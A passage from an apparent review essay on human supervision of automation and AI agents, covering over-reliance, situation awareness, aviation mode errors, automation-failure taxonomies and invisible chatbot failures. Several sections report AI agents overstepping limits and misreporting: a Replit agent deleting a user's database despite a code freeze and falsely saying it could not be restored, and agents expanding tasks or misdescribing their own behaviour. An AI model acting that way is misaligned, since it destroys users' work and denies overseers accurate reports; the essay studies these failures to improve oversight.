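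If a warning lowers c to zero without changing d′, the reviewer becomes more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. On the theory's standard assumptions, over-reliance then drops from 60 to 24 percent, but under-reliance rises from 5 to 24 percent. Because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, the team's accuracy falls from 84 to 76 percent. The original 84 percent is about the best that anyone with this sensitivity could achieve with this AI. Accepting 60 percent of the wrong answers, though it looks careless, is therefore close to optimal if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

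If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the same reviewer should reject nearly half of the right answers to catch about nine in ten of the wrong ones. To judge from an over-reliance rate whether someone is reviewing badly, we also need to know the AI's error rate, the reviewer's sensitivity and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### Experiments with language models

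Many proposed remedies for over-reliance on language models are warnings or changes in how the model presents its answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such remedies on 400 online participants. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose the advice in advance so that half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

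A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth got an argument or calculation that stopped short of the answer, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 36.0 percent before the advice to 46.1 percent after it. It would have reached 62.1 percent if each pair had always gone with whichever member was right. Highlighting and withheld answers both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, but that decline was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer improved the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. None of the three improved this ratio on the jar estimates.

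The result for the disclaimer is weak evidence. Bo and colleagues compared three interventions with the control on two tasks, which makes at least six comparisons. If none of the interventions worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would still be about one in four. The researchers also doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working once people had seen it many times. The broader pattern is more convincing because it is what we would expect if the interventions mostly changed response bias and left sensitivity alone. The interventions gave participants no new evidence about the answer, only more reason to doubt the advice or more work to extract it.

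People also could not tell from their confidence when they had made a mistake. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. This is a problem for any workflow in which people ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is also much worse than the language models people now use. The experiment shows how people respond to frequent errors, but it may understate how often they would miss rare ones, because steady reliability made monitoring worse in the flight simulation.

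*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations rather than warnings. Participants got AI advice based on several kinds of data, either combined into one recommendation or split by kind, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was combined and by 3.8 points when it was split. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They may only have made people more willing to accept advice, which raises the overall reliance score whenever most of the advice is right.

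One response is to vary the help according to the user's state. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people believe plausible explanations without checking them closely, and proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. It sensibly counts this as a success only if under-reliance falls without an equal rise in over-reliance. But a user's trust may be low because the AI has been making mistakes, in which case an explanation that restores trust would do harm.

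### Outputs that do not fit the table

All these measures need a discrete output that a person can accept or reject, and a known right answer. The jar estimates don't fully meet the first requirement, since people can move part of the way toward the advice. Bo and colleagues found that 79.7 percent of responses counted as reliance if any movement toward the advice was enough, but only 32.7 percent did if the person had to adopt it almost entirely. The same problem arises when a developer keeps most of an agent's code and rewrites the rest, but there the partial reliance can't be measured as a distance between numbers.

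Some questions may have no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and Mitchell and colleagues make it about long texts and code. A researcher can ask experts to grade such output, but if the experts disagree, the same decision to rely on it can count as over-reliance or good judgement, depending on the expert.

Sometimes the person has no chance to accept or reject what the AI does. The Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database without requesting his approval. If we said that he over-relied on the agent to follow his code freeze, almost any harm done by a machine that someone chose to switch on would also count as over-reliance, and the category would no longer distinguish Lemkin's case from Grigorev's.

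Schemmer and colleagues' measures also require the person to answer before seeing the advice. People supervising an agent rarely do this, because writing out each command themselves first would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Bo and colleagues chose the two-step design partly because it makes people engage with the task, and they warn that showing the advice immediately can produce artificially high over-reliance. That higher rate may well be artificial in an experiment about students checking their homework, but it may be closer to the real rate among people approving an agent's commands.

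*Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) argues that Lee and See's concept of trust suits tasks that amount to signal detection, but has reached its limit for more autonomous systems. Chiou expects that understanding trust in those systems will require studying how people's and machines' decisions depend on one another, whether their values align, and how the situation changes.

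When each step of an agent's work is right or wrong by itself, reliance can be measured by whether a person correctly accepts or rejects each one. But some steps can only be judged together. Unpacking Grigorev's old Terraform folder destroyed nothing, and "terraform destroy" would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates if the state file had listed only them. A reviewer scoring the steps one at a time could have approved the unpacking, but could have judged the deletion correctly only by knowing what the unpacking had changed.

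## Situation awareness

To judge the deletion correctly, Grigorev needed an up-to-date picture of what the agent had done and what its next command would do. Researchers call this situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) sets out the model most researchers use. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person's limited attention and working memory constrain all three.

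The main reason to classify failures this way is that someone who misunderstands the situation can fail even if they do everything else well. Given what Grigorev believed, letting the command run was reasonable. The levels also suggest different remedies. Someone who misses the swapped file needs an alert, someone who sees the swap but not its significance needs to learn what a state file does, and someone who understands both but does not foresee the deletion needs a preview of what the command will remove.

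Unlike over-reliance, awareness does not depend on the outcome, so an experimenter can assess it by stopping a simulator before anything goes wrong and finding out what the operator knows.

### Errors at each level

Endsley turned the three levels into a taxonomy of errors, which Jones and Endsley used in 1996 to classify incident reports. Several categories refer to a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system behaves.

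| Level | What the person lacks | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | A relevant fact | The information is missing or hard to detect, or the person fails to monitor it, misreads it or forgets it |
| 2. Comprehension | The meaning of the facts | The person has no mental model, uses the wrong one, or relies too much on what usually happens |
| 3. Projection | What comes next | The person's mental model is too poor for prediction, or the person extends a trend too far |

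Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reprints Endsley's coding of 14 aviation accidents. The list has 26 entries, with 17 at level 1, seven at level 2 and two at level 3. In one accident, an aircraft ran out of fuel. Its crew did not grasp the significance of their situation (level 2) or project how much time they had (level 3), while the controller lacked the data (level 1). Each entry is therefore one person's error, and a single accident can have several entries.

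Jones and Endsley applied the taxonomy to 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential US database of reports from pilots and controllers. About 76 percent of the errors were at level 1, 20 percent at level 2 and 3 percent at level 3. The largest category was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted the person. Gawron's example is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. The crew was absorbed in a landing gear problem when a light push on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold, and they did not hear the altitude alert.

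These counts probably overstate the share of level 1. People can easily report a reading they missed, but they may never discover that they misunderstood the system. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration team that suspected the same bias in its own data. The team found a lack of mode awareness (not knowing which setting the automation was in) in only 6 percent of reports, and remarked that people can hardly report what they are unaware of. The levels also depend on each other. Grigorev's missed file led to a misunderstanding and then a failed prediction, which a coder could count as one error or three.

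### Out of the loop

In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control, which hid the developing problem from the crew. When the captain disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive before he regained control.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) explains how the out-of-the-loop problem develops. When a computer takes over a task, the operator's job shifts from doing the task to monitoring it. If the computer rarely fails, the operator becomes complacent. Even an operator who keeps watching understands the process less well than one who makes the decisions. When the computer reaches a situation it can't handle, the operator has to notice this, work out the state of the system and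 choose a response, perhaps with skills that have faded. Each step adds delay, during which the state of the system may get worse.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account with a navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that gives advice using coded knowledge, and had different amounts of control over the decisions. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide unaided. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and giving people more control reduced the loss of awareness. Participants using automation perceived the information about as well as those working manually, but their comprehension of it was worse.

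Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. That fits their result, since boredom or inattention should have harmed perception too. But the result contrasts with the incident reports, where most errors were failures to perceive. A short laboratory task leaves little time for attention to drift, while a cockpit crew has hours of flight and many other jobs. Inattention and passive processing could both plausibly take a person out of the loop, but an alert would help only with inattention, when the person has stopped looking.

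Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) restates Bainbridge's irony as the "automation conundrum", in which people's awareness falls as a system becomes more reliable. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people had better awareness at some higher levels of automation, possibly because these levels freed their attention. This benefit tends to disappear when experimenters add a second task.

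### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a command. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. On the Airbus A320, for instance, pilots could set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* lists three cases in which they apparently confused the two:

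- In July 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick intended a three-degree descent but was in vertical speed mode, and almost landed three miles short.
- In June 1990, a pilot at San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error after descending well below the proper path.
- In January 1992, a crew near Strasbourg seems to have selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft crashed, killing most of those on board.

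"Mode error" is a more useful label than "misperception", which could cover all three, because it identifies the two settings that pilots confused and so points to something a designer could change.

A machine may also change modes without a direct command. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an automation surprise as one in which the automation does, or fails to do, something the crew does not expect. They found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an instruction immediately before, users have gaps in their mental models, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through a target altitude, rather than from the displays, and by then they may have little time to recover.

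Sarter and Woods had earlier tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator, 14 of whom had flown highly automated aircraft in regular service. During an aborted takeoff, only four managed the automation correctly. When the signal guiding the final descent failed, some took several minutes to notice, although its indication had vanished from the display they were looking at. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots who are unaware of such gaps in their knowledge would not think to ask for more training, and a survey of pilots' difficulties would underestimate the problem.

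Mode awareness overlaps heavily with Endsley's scheme. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and having difficulty predicting its behavior. These are close to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. Woods and Sarter differ from Endsley mainly in treating the failure as a breakdown in coordination between crew and automation, and they object to blaming either one alone.

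### Sorting 26 aircraft cases

*Automation in Aviation* lists 26 accidents and incidents between 1972 and 2013 that illustrate problems with automation. Endsley later sorted them into three overlapping groups:

| Group | Share of the 26 cases |
|---|---|
| Out-of-the-loop or awareness problems: people detect and respond to events too slowly | 58% |
| Interaction problems: people have trouble directing the automation | 36% |
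| Automation confusion: people have trouble understanding what it is doing | 27% |

The shares add up to 121 percent because some cases belong to more than one group. Out of 26 cases, they correspond to about 15, 9 and 7, although 9 out of 26 is 35 percent, not 36.

The categories seem to cover the cases well, but the boundaries between them are unclear. Someone confused about what the automation is doing has a comprehension problem by Endsley's own definition, so most of the "confusion" cases could also count as lost awareness. The Strasbourg case could plausibly fit all three groups. Endsley gave only the totals, not the group assigned to each case, so another coder cannot check the sorting. The 58 percent figure is also not an estimate of how often lost awareness causes accidents in general, since the list consists of chosen examples.

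### Measuring awareness

The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, asks the participant about the current situation and compares the answers with the simulation's true state.

Kaber and Endsley used it with 30 students in a simple control task. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved toward the centre of a screen at different speeds, and participants had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many to eliminate them all, so participants needed a strategy. At each freeze, they answered questions about what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next. For example, an experimenter might ask which boxes were on the screen, which was most urgent and which would arrive first.

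Each student completed four ten-minute trials. Two had three freezes each, and the other two had three simulated automation failures, during which the student took manual control for a minute. Keeping freezes and failures in separate trials prevented the questions from disrupting the takeovers, but it also meant the researchers could not measure what a student knew at the moment of a particular failure. They could only check whether conditions with better awareness also had better recoveries.

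Freezing a scenario to question people has an advantage over asking them afterwards, when they may have worked out what was going on. Endsley makes this complaint about Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear study, in which they questioned operators at the end of each scenario. But freezing tests memory, and an experienced operator may not remember a reading because they know exactly where to find it. Researchers also have to decide in advance which facts matter, which is harder when an agent can choose its own route to a goal.

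### Watching an agent

For a person supervising a software agent, the three levels become knowledge of events, plans and next actions:

| Level | What the supervisor needs to know | In Grigorev's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which events have occurred: files changed, commands run, errors returned | The agent replaced the state file |
| 2. Comprehension | Which plan the agent is following, and what the events mean for it | The cleanup now covered the live platform as well as the duplicates |
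| 3. Projection | Which action comes next, and what it will change | "Terraform destroy" would delete the database |

A developer who knows an agent's plan at the start can still lose track of what the agent is doing. In discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, developers described agents that reinterpreted the plan, changed its criteria or expanded the task. Some developers skimmed the agent's conversation for signs of drift, and one had set up monitors to detect stalled agents. Mitchell and colleagues, however, cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

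They also point out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. A pilot can check the autopilot against an altimeter, but an agent's user may get most of their information from the agent's summary. The Replit agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database. He could read that message correctly and still have a false picture of the situation. Classifying this as a level 1 error because he lacked correct information would be accurate, but it would hide that the agent had supplied false information.

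Supervisors also look in different places when they use an agent. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study that recorded brain activity while people built software, compared agents with AI assistants that do not act on their own. With an assistant, the most common cycle went from the prompt to the AI's output and then to the code (26 percent of cycles). With an agent, it went straight from the prompt to the running app (28 percent), bypassing the output and the code.

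*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understood the websites they had made. Agent users were worse at recalling function names and page elements, recognising pieces of their code and stating what a function was for. They were not clearly worse at explaining how a change to the code would affect the website, which is odd if projection depends on the two lower levels. The paper suggests that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that people understood how the site behaved without understanding its code. The second explanation fits the habit of checking the app. Checking the app would not have protected Grigorev, whose course platform could have looked normal until the command ran.

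Neither result shows what people know about an agent while it is working. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer by tracking participants' gaze, pulse and clicks as they supervised a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. The study followed participants from surface checks to detecting and fixing the defect. Gaze data can help show whether someone who missed the defect ever looked at the faulty line, which accident investigators usually have to guess.

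*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 12 worried about gradually losing their understanding of the codebase and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. Yet 11 preferred check-ins only at key milestones. This is a sensible use of their time, but they would have to rebuild their picture of the work at each milestone, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did before a shift.

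### Knowing without being able to act

Once investigators know which reading mattered, they can almost always say that someone failed to notice or understand it, which is one reason critics call the concept of lost awareness circular. Woods and Sarter warn that the important fact looks obvious to reviewers who know the outcome, although the crew saw it among many others that turned out not to matter.

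Some failures do not involve misunderstanding the situation. When Grigorev overruled the agent's advice about infrastructure, he made a decision about risk, which none of the levels of situation awareness describes.

In other cases a person knows what is wrong but cannot stop it. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a strong tailwind. The aircraft's logic did not register that it was on the ground and delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers, which help an aircraft stop. The aircraft overran the runway, and two people died. A better sense of whether they had landed would not have let the pilots release the spoilers. Similarly, someone might watch an agent delete files and know which will go next, but be unable to save them because the agent reads new messages only after finishing its current step.

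Woods and Sarter heard pilots ask, "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A freeze test could include this question, but a correct answer would be useful only if the stop control worked in time. Testing the control requires triggering it while the agent is running and measuring how much the agent does before it stops.

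## Catalogues of automation failure mechanisms

How easily a person can stop a machine depends partly on how the machine has failed. A pilot can switch off a malfunctioning autopilot, but has much more to work out if one faulty sensor sends false data to several systems. Some researchers therefore classify failures of the automation itself.

Engineers can look for many of these failures before anyone gets hurt. They can see from a wiring diagram that a powerful control system depends on a single sensor, though they can't detect over-reliance that way. A catalogue can also widen what experimenters test. Loft, a psychologist who studies automation, admits that most experiments, including his own, give participants a fixed number of failures at random moments, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. In aviation and defence, however, he has seen operators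 learn which conditions cause failures and predict when they will need to step in.

To build a catalogue, researchers have to decide what counts as an automation failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A sensor had given false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. Many people said that the automation had not failed, since the software did what it was programmed to do. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, object that this view counts only the controller as "the automation" and leaves out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening. But a definition can also be too broad. Caldwell points out that if any misunderstanding of automation counts, a student pilot who has not yet learned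 how the autopilot works has experienced an automation failure.

### Skraaning and Jamieson's four groups

Skraaning and Jamieson, who also criticised levels of automation, looked for a definition between these extremes in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They classify failure mechanisms by shared characteristics. A mechanism is a characteristic pattern in which components, software or people work poorly, alone or together. They distinguish it from the event that triggered it and from the crew's response.

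| Group | What goes wrong | An accident that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A single component or function fails | Ice on the instruments of Midwest Express Flight 490 left it without a reliable airspeed reading |
| Systemic automation failure | Parts of the automation interact badly, or the automation operates outside the conditions it was designed for | Near Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 cut power as if the aircraft were landing, while the autopilot held the flight path until the aircraft stalled |
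| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit its users, for example because it hides a mode from them | At San Francisco in 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 did not realise that the autothrottle was no longer maintaining their speed |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | People misunderstand the automation or operate it wrongly, often because of poor training, workload or company policy | Near Miami in 1972, the Eastern Air Lines crew disengaged the altitude hold by accident |

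Skraaning and Jamieson call the first three groups "automation-induced" and keep the fourth separate. One accident can involve several mechanisms, and they put the Turkish and Asiana crashes under both systemic failure and interaction breakdown. Their label for the Miami crash, "inadvertent deactivation", describes how the aircraft began to descend. It is compatible with the situation awareness researchers' label, "failure to monitor", which describes why nobody noticed the descent.

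The journal then invited commentaries and received fifteen. Four of them raised designers' lack of foresight, which Skraaning and Jamieson agreed they should have included from the start. Mumaw's commentary described more accidents, which suggested further changes. On Kenya Airways Flight 507, the automatic system was never on, so a mechanism that covered switching automation on or off by accident also needed to cover forgetting to switch it on. On Aeroflot Nord Flight 821, automation had compensated for unusual control conditions until it disengaged. Bainbridge had described this kind of camouflage, but the original taxonomy included it only when it hid a failed component. Skraaning and Jamieson also extended "loss of power" to hydraulic and pneumatic power, and reworded some entries that might seem to blame operators.

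They were less sure about Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, which had lost some of its automated functions. They had considered this a pilot's misconception, but Mumaw's account suggested an elementary failure. If a more detailed account can change a case's classification from human misconception to machine failure, a coder working from a short incident report could easily choose the wrong group.

Skraaning and Jamieson found that revision also had drawbacks. The description of each mechanism became more complicated as they accounted for more variations, and details such as weather made some mechanisms harder to apply in other industries.

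### Skill, rule and knowledge

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) starts from the kind of behaviour that automation performs, using three levels that the engineer Jens Rasmussen used to describe people. Skill-based behaviour is practised action, such as steering. Rule-based behaviour is recognising a familiar sign and responding accordingly. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the world works.

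An autopilot holding a heading uses something like a skill, whereas MCAS followed a rule. If the angle of attack was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and it repeated this for as long as all three conditions held. Boeing later also required that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors agree and that MCAS had not already activated during the same event.

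A person watching the sensor could have relied on knowledge instead. The sensor had indicated a high angle of attack since the start of the flight, but the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally, so the obvious conclusion was that the sensor had failed.

Van Paassen and colleagues derive four classes of failure from this comparison. The right-hand column shows where Skraaning and Jamieson think each class fits in their taxonomy.

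| Class | Example | Closest match in Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: a sensor, motor, data link or power supply fails | On Qantas Flight 72, some data carried the wrong label | Elementary failures, plus faulty sensors, which they had listed as systemic |
| Design-induced: the automation works as built, but in a situation its designers did not foresee | When a 737 MAX lost a door plug, the cockpit door opened automatically and blocked a lavatory door | Systemic failures, such as operating outside the design basis |
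| Coordination: people can't observe, understand or control the automation well enough | A car brakes for no reason, and the driver has no quick way to override it | Interaction breakdowns |
| Systemic: automated functions interfere with each other or compete for a person's attention | The false reading on the 737 MAX also distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude and set off a stall warning | Systemic failures and interaction breakdowns combined |

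The two schemes overlap, but they use "systemic" differently, so adding up "systemic" failures from both would mix two categories. The four-class scheme describes automation, so none of its classes corresponds to slips and misconceptions. The mapping comes from reading definitions, not from coding the same accidents under both schemes.

Skraaning and Jamieson doubt that the three levels organise the four classes. Basic failures match skills and design-induced failures match rules, but the correspondence is much weaker for coordination and systemic failures. This criticism seems right, because those failures involve several people or machines and so are unlikely to correspond to a level at which any one of them operates.

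Van Paassen and colleagues also assumed that current automation lacks knowledge-based behaviour, so they included no class for bad reasoning. AI agents have made this a serious gap. When Grigorev's coding agent chose "terraform destroy", no hardware had failed. One could classify the choice as design-induced, but then almost any bad decision by an agent would count as its designers' failure to foresee the situation.

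### Barriers between event and accident

In her 2024 commentary, Endsley proposed a model that puts less weight on the type of failure. It starts with an event, such as a false sensor reading, and ends with a bad outcome. Between them are barriers that could stop the event from leading to the outcome, including training, company policy, and the design of the automation and its interface.

This is closer to what a practitioner needs. For example, Grigorev's deletion protection and independent backups help whether a missing file or poor reasoning causes the next bad command.

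Skraaning and Jamieson complain that Endsley's diagram consists of lists with a vague arrow and barely a paragraph of explanation, so it cannot show what causes what. A reader cannot tell from it, for example, whether training or a better display would do more against a particular event. The 737 MAX also shows why the mechanism matters when designing barriers. Boeing expected pilots to handle an MCAS failure with a standard checklist. But the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also produced many alarms and instrument errors, and the pilots were busy diagnosing those when MCAS activated. Boeing might have foreseen that the fault would weaken this barrier if it had traced everything that depended on the sensor.

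### Joint activity

Dekker and Woods treat people and machines as partners in a joint activity and locate failure in the coordination between them. They describe dangerous automation as "strong" (it has a lot of authority), "silent" (it reveals little about what it is doing), and "difficult to direct." It is also literal-minded, meaning that it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real world. Terraform, for example, treated Grigorev's account as empty because its state file was missing.

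The second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, shows why being able to redirect a machine matters. After the first crash, Boeing told pilots to control the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, with a hand wheel. On Flight 302, MCAS commanded a dive so fast that the pilots could not overcome the aerodynamic forces by hand. Their only remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

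In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability means users can see what a machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can smoothly redirect it when they see a need to. Both failed in Jason Lemkin's case. The Replit agent ignored his code freeze, which was a failure of directability, and misinformed him about recovery, which was a failure of observability.

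*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) adds that partners usually tacitly agree to work together, and rely on subtle signals to tell whether the other is still taking part. Pritchett, another of the fifteen commentators, makes a similar point from her experience of managing people. Some warn her when they may soon need help, while others, like automation, give no warning until they are deep in a crisis, so she avoids giving them urgent work.

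Skraaning and Jamieson enjoy this literature but doubt that it produces testable concepts. This judgment is too harsh on observability and directability, because an experimenter could measure how long people take to notice that a machine has changed its plan and how many steps they need to change it back. "Literal-minded" is harder to use as a category, because almost any machine that acts on false data qualifies.

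In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke (2024) wants researchers to predict how a whole system of people and machines will respond to a failure. She describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which three-member teams took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member was a confederate who played an autonomous system and deliberately made mistakes, such as misunderstanding messages. At other times, part of a display failed.

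When the display failed, the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the "autonomous" teammate failed, only repeated requests worked, and many teams gave up on the photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault, because they expected an AI to know the task better than newcomers. So the kind of failure can change how people respond. But the display and the teammate had different jobs, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from expectations about AI.

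Woods (2025) has since applied the argument to AI agents, warning that the more capable they are, the larger the consequences when they misbehave.

### What driving researchers have tested

Kanaan and Donmez (2024) reviewed 164 experimental studies of automated driving and used the taxonomy to classify 93 failure events. According to Skraaning and Jamieson's rejoinder, 82 of these were interaction breakdowns in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Another 22 were takeover scenarios that could have come from elementary failures, and only two were systemic failures.

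The rejoinder gives the 82 as 88 percent, which fits a total of 93, but it gives the 22 as 20 percent, when 22 of 93 is 24 percent. The three counts add up to 106, so either some events belong to more than one group or the counts mix events with studies. Some of the 164 studies may have had no failure to classify, so the 93 events placed do not imply coverage of 57 percent. None of these problems is large enough to explain the shortage of systemic failures.

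Skraaning and Jamieson had suspected that experimenters relied almost entirely on sudden, unexplained losses of function, which are elementary failures. In driving research the most common type was different, but there was just as little variety. Kanaan and Donmez suggest that researchers may not know how new systems will fail, may lack the resources to simulate more realistic failures, may not need variety to answer their questions, or may choose what is convenient.

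The classification may be unreliable because a simulated failure does not always have a mechanism. If the simulator hands control back to the driver without a reason, a coder has to guess what would have caused this in a real car. Experts can disagree even when the cause is known. Roberts, who also applied the taxonomy to driving, considers it a known limitation of the system when bad weather stops a car's sensors from reading lane markings, and groups such limitations with elementary failures. Kanaan and Donmez list weather-related sensor failures as systemic.

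### The dispute over purpose

Several commentators wanted a tool for preventing accidents. Endsley complained that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. For example, it lists accidental deactivation as a human slip, although a poor interface can also cause such slips. A pilot might misunderstand the automation because of inadequate training, which the taxonomy puts under slips and misconceptions, or because the automation is too complex, which belongs under interaction breakdowns.

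Skraaning and Jamieson replied that taxonomies classify, and that they would have built a causal diagram if they had wanted to show causes. That is fair, but the categories still have to be distinguishable. Loft asked how a hidden flaw in the automation's logic differs from a hidden mode. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually intend the mode but not the flaw. A coder who has only a record of what the aircraft did may be unable to tell the two apart.

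One remedy is to record causes and effects separately. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz use reports from about 450 deployments of an underwater robot to build a taxonomy that relates the cause of each failure to its conditions and effects. Chiou proposes letting one case carry several labels, which would bring together the people responsible for different parts of a system to fix it. Multiple labels would suit a company reviewing an accident, but would be less helpful to an experimenter, who needs cases that clearly belong to one kind of failure or another to compare them.

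Endsley also said the taxonomy blames operators, because every entry under slips and misconceptions describes an operator's mistake without tracing it to design or management. This is wrong, since most entries cite causes such as poor usability, inadequate training, fatigue or company policy. Chiou makes a stronger version of the complaint, which is that the term "automation failure" may lead investigators to look at the technology, and "human performance challenges" at the operator, while neither directs them to the company or its regulator. Skraaning and Jamieson's new wording should help, but they still keep human and organisational slips outside the "automation-induced" group. Cooke thinks this separation is misleading, because a design, or even a name like Tesla's "Autopilot", can give people the wrong idea of what a system does.

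The most serious objection to the taxonomy is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to its 13 types of failure. Endsley found no clear difference in outcomes among Gawron's 26 aviation cases. This is weak evidence, because a list of accidents and serious incidents omits most of the failures that crews handled well. Pritchett argues that the cause often does not matter to operators at the time. Their first job is to stabilise the situation, often by disengaging the automation and doing the task themselves. But this works only if they know what to disengage, and the pilots in the first 737 MAX crash did not know that MCAS existed.

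Skraaning and Jamieson concede that they lack this evidence, and are using a simulator to study how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. For now, the taxonomy offers little basis for predicting which failures people will handle badly. They say they built it to make experiments more realistic, and for that purpose it only has to help researchers think of failures they would otherwise overlook. The driving review shows that researchers need this help. Smith and Spencer had independently developed a similar taxonomy to help experts invent unusual test scenarios for autonomous aircraft systems, which suggests that the approach is useful in practice.

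Realism also depends on how often failures happen. Loft notes that people often miss the first failure of an automated system and catch later ones more reliably, yet most studies include several failures in one session. An experimenter could choose a realistic sensor fault from the taxonomy and still overestimate how well people would detect it after months without a failure.

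## Failures found in conversations with language models

Researchers can also use records of ordinary use to learn which failures are realistic. Most of the evidence behind the older schemes covers only failures that an experimenter chose or that somebody noticed and reported. A chatbot service can store every conversation, so someone who reads the transcripts later may find wrong answers that users didn't notice.

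Researchers can also use a random sample of conversation logs to estimate how often a chatbot answers the wrong question. They can't do this with a list of chosen accidents because it doesn't include the total number of conversations. Companies that run AI products usually monitor completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, all of which can look good even when a user has accepted a wrong answer.

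Logs contain only what the user typed, so researchers have to infer what the user wanted and believed, and what they did afterwards.

### Eight archetypes of invisible failure

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analyses 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats without names. A failure is "visible" if the user reacts to it, for example by correcting the AI, complaining or repeating the request, and "invisible" if the user gives no sign of noticing it.

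Language models annotated the transcripts in two stages. First, three models separately read each transcript and recorded dozens of signals, such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI". One of the three then used all the recorded signals to decide whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the failure was visible, and which archetypes it fitted. A conversation can fit several archetypes. The examples below are invented.

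| Archetype | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI presents wrong information as certain, and the user accepts it | A student copies a made-up quotation into an essay |
| Silent mismatch | The AI pursues a different goal from the user's, plausibly enough that neither objects | A tenant asks how to leave a lease early and gets a good guide to not renewing it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the original goal | A request for a 50-word product description turns into a marketing plan |
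| Death spiral | The AI keeps giving much the same output despite corrections | A programmer reports an error three times and gets the same code back |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without saying so | A houseplant is safe for cats, then two replies later it is toxic |
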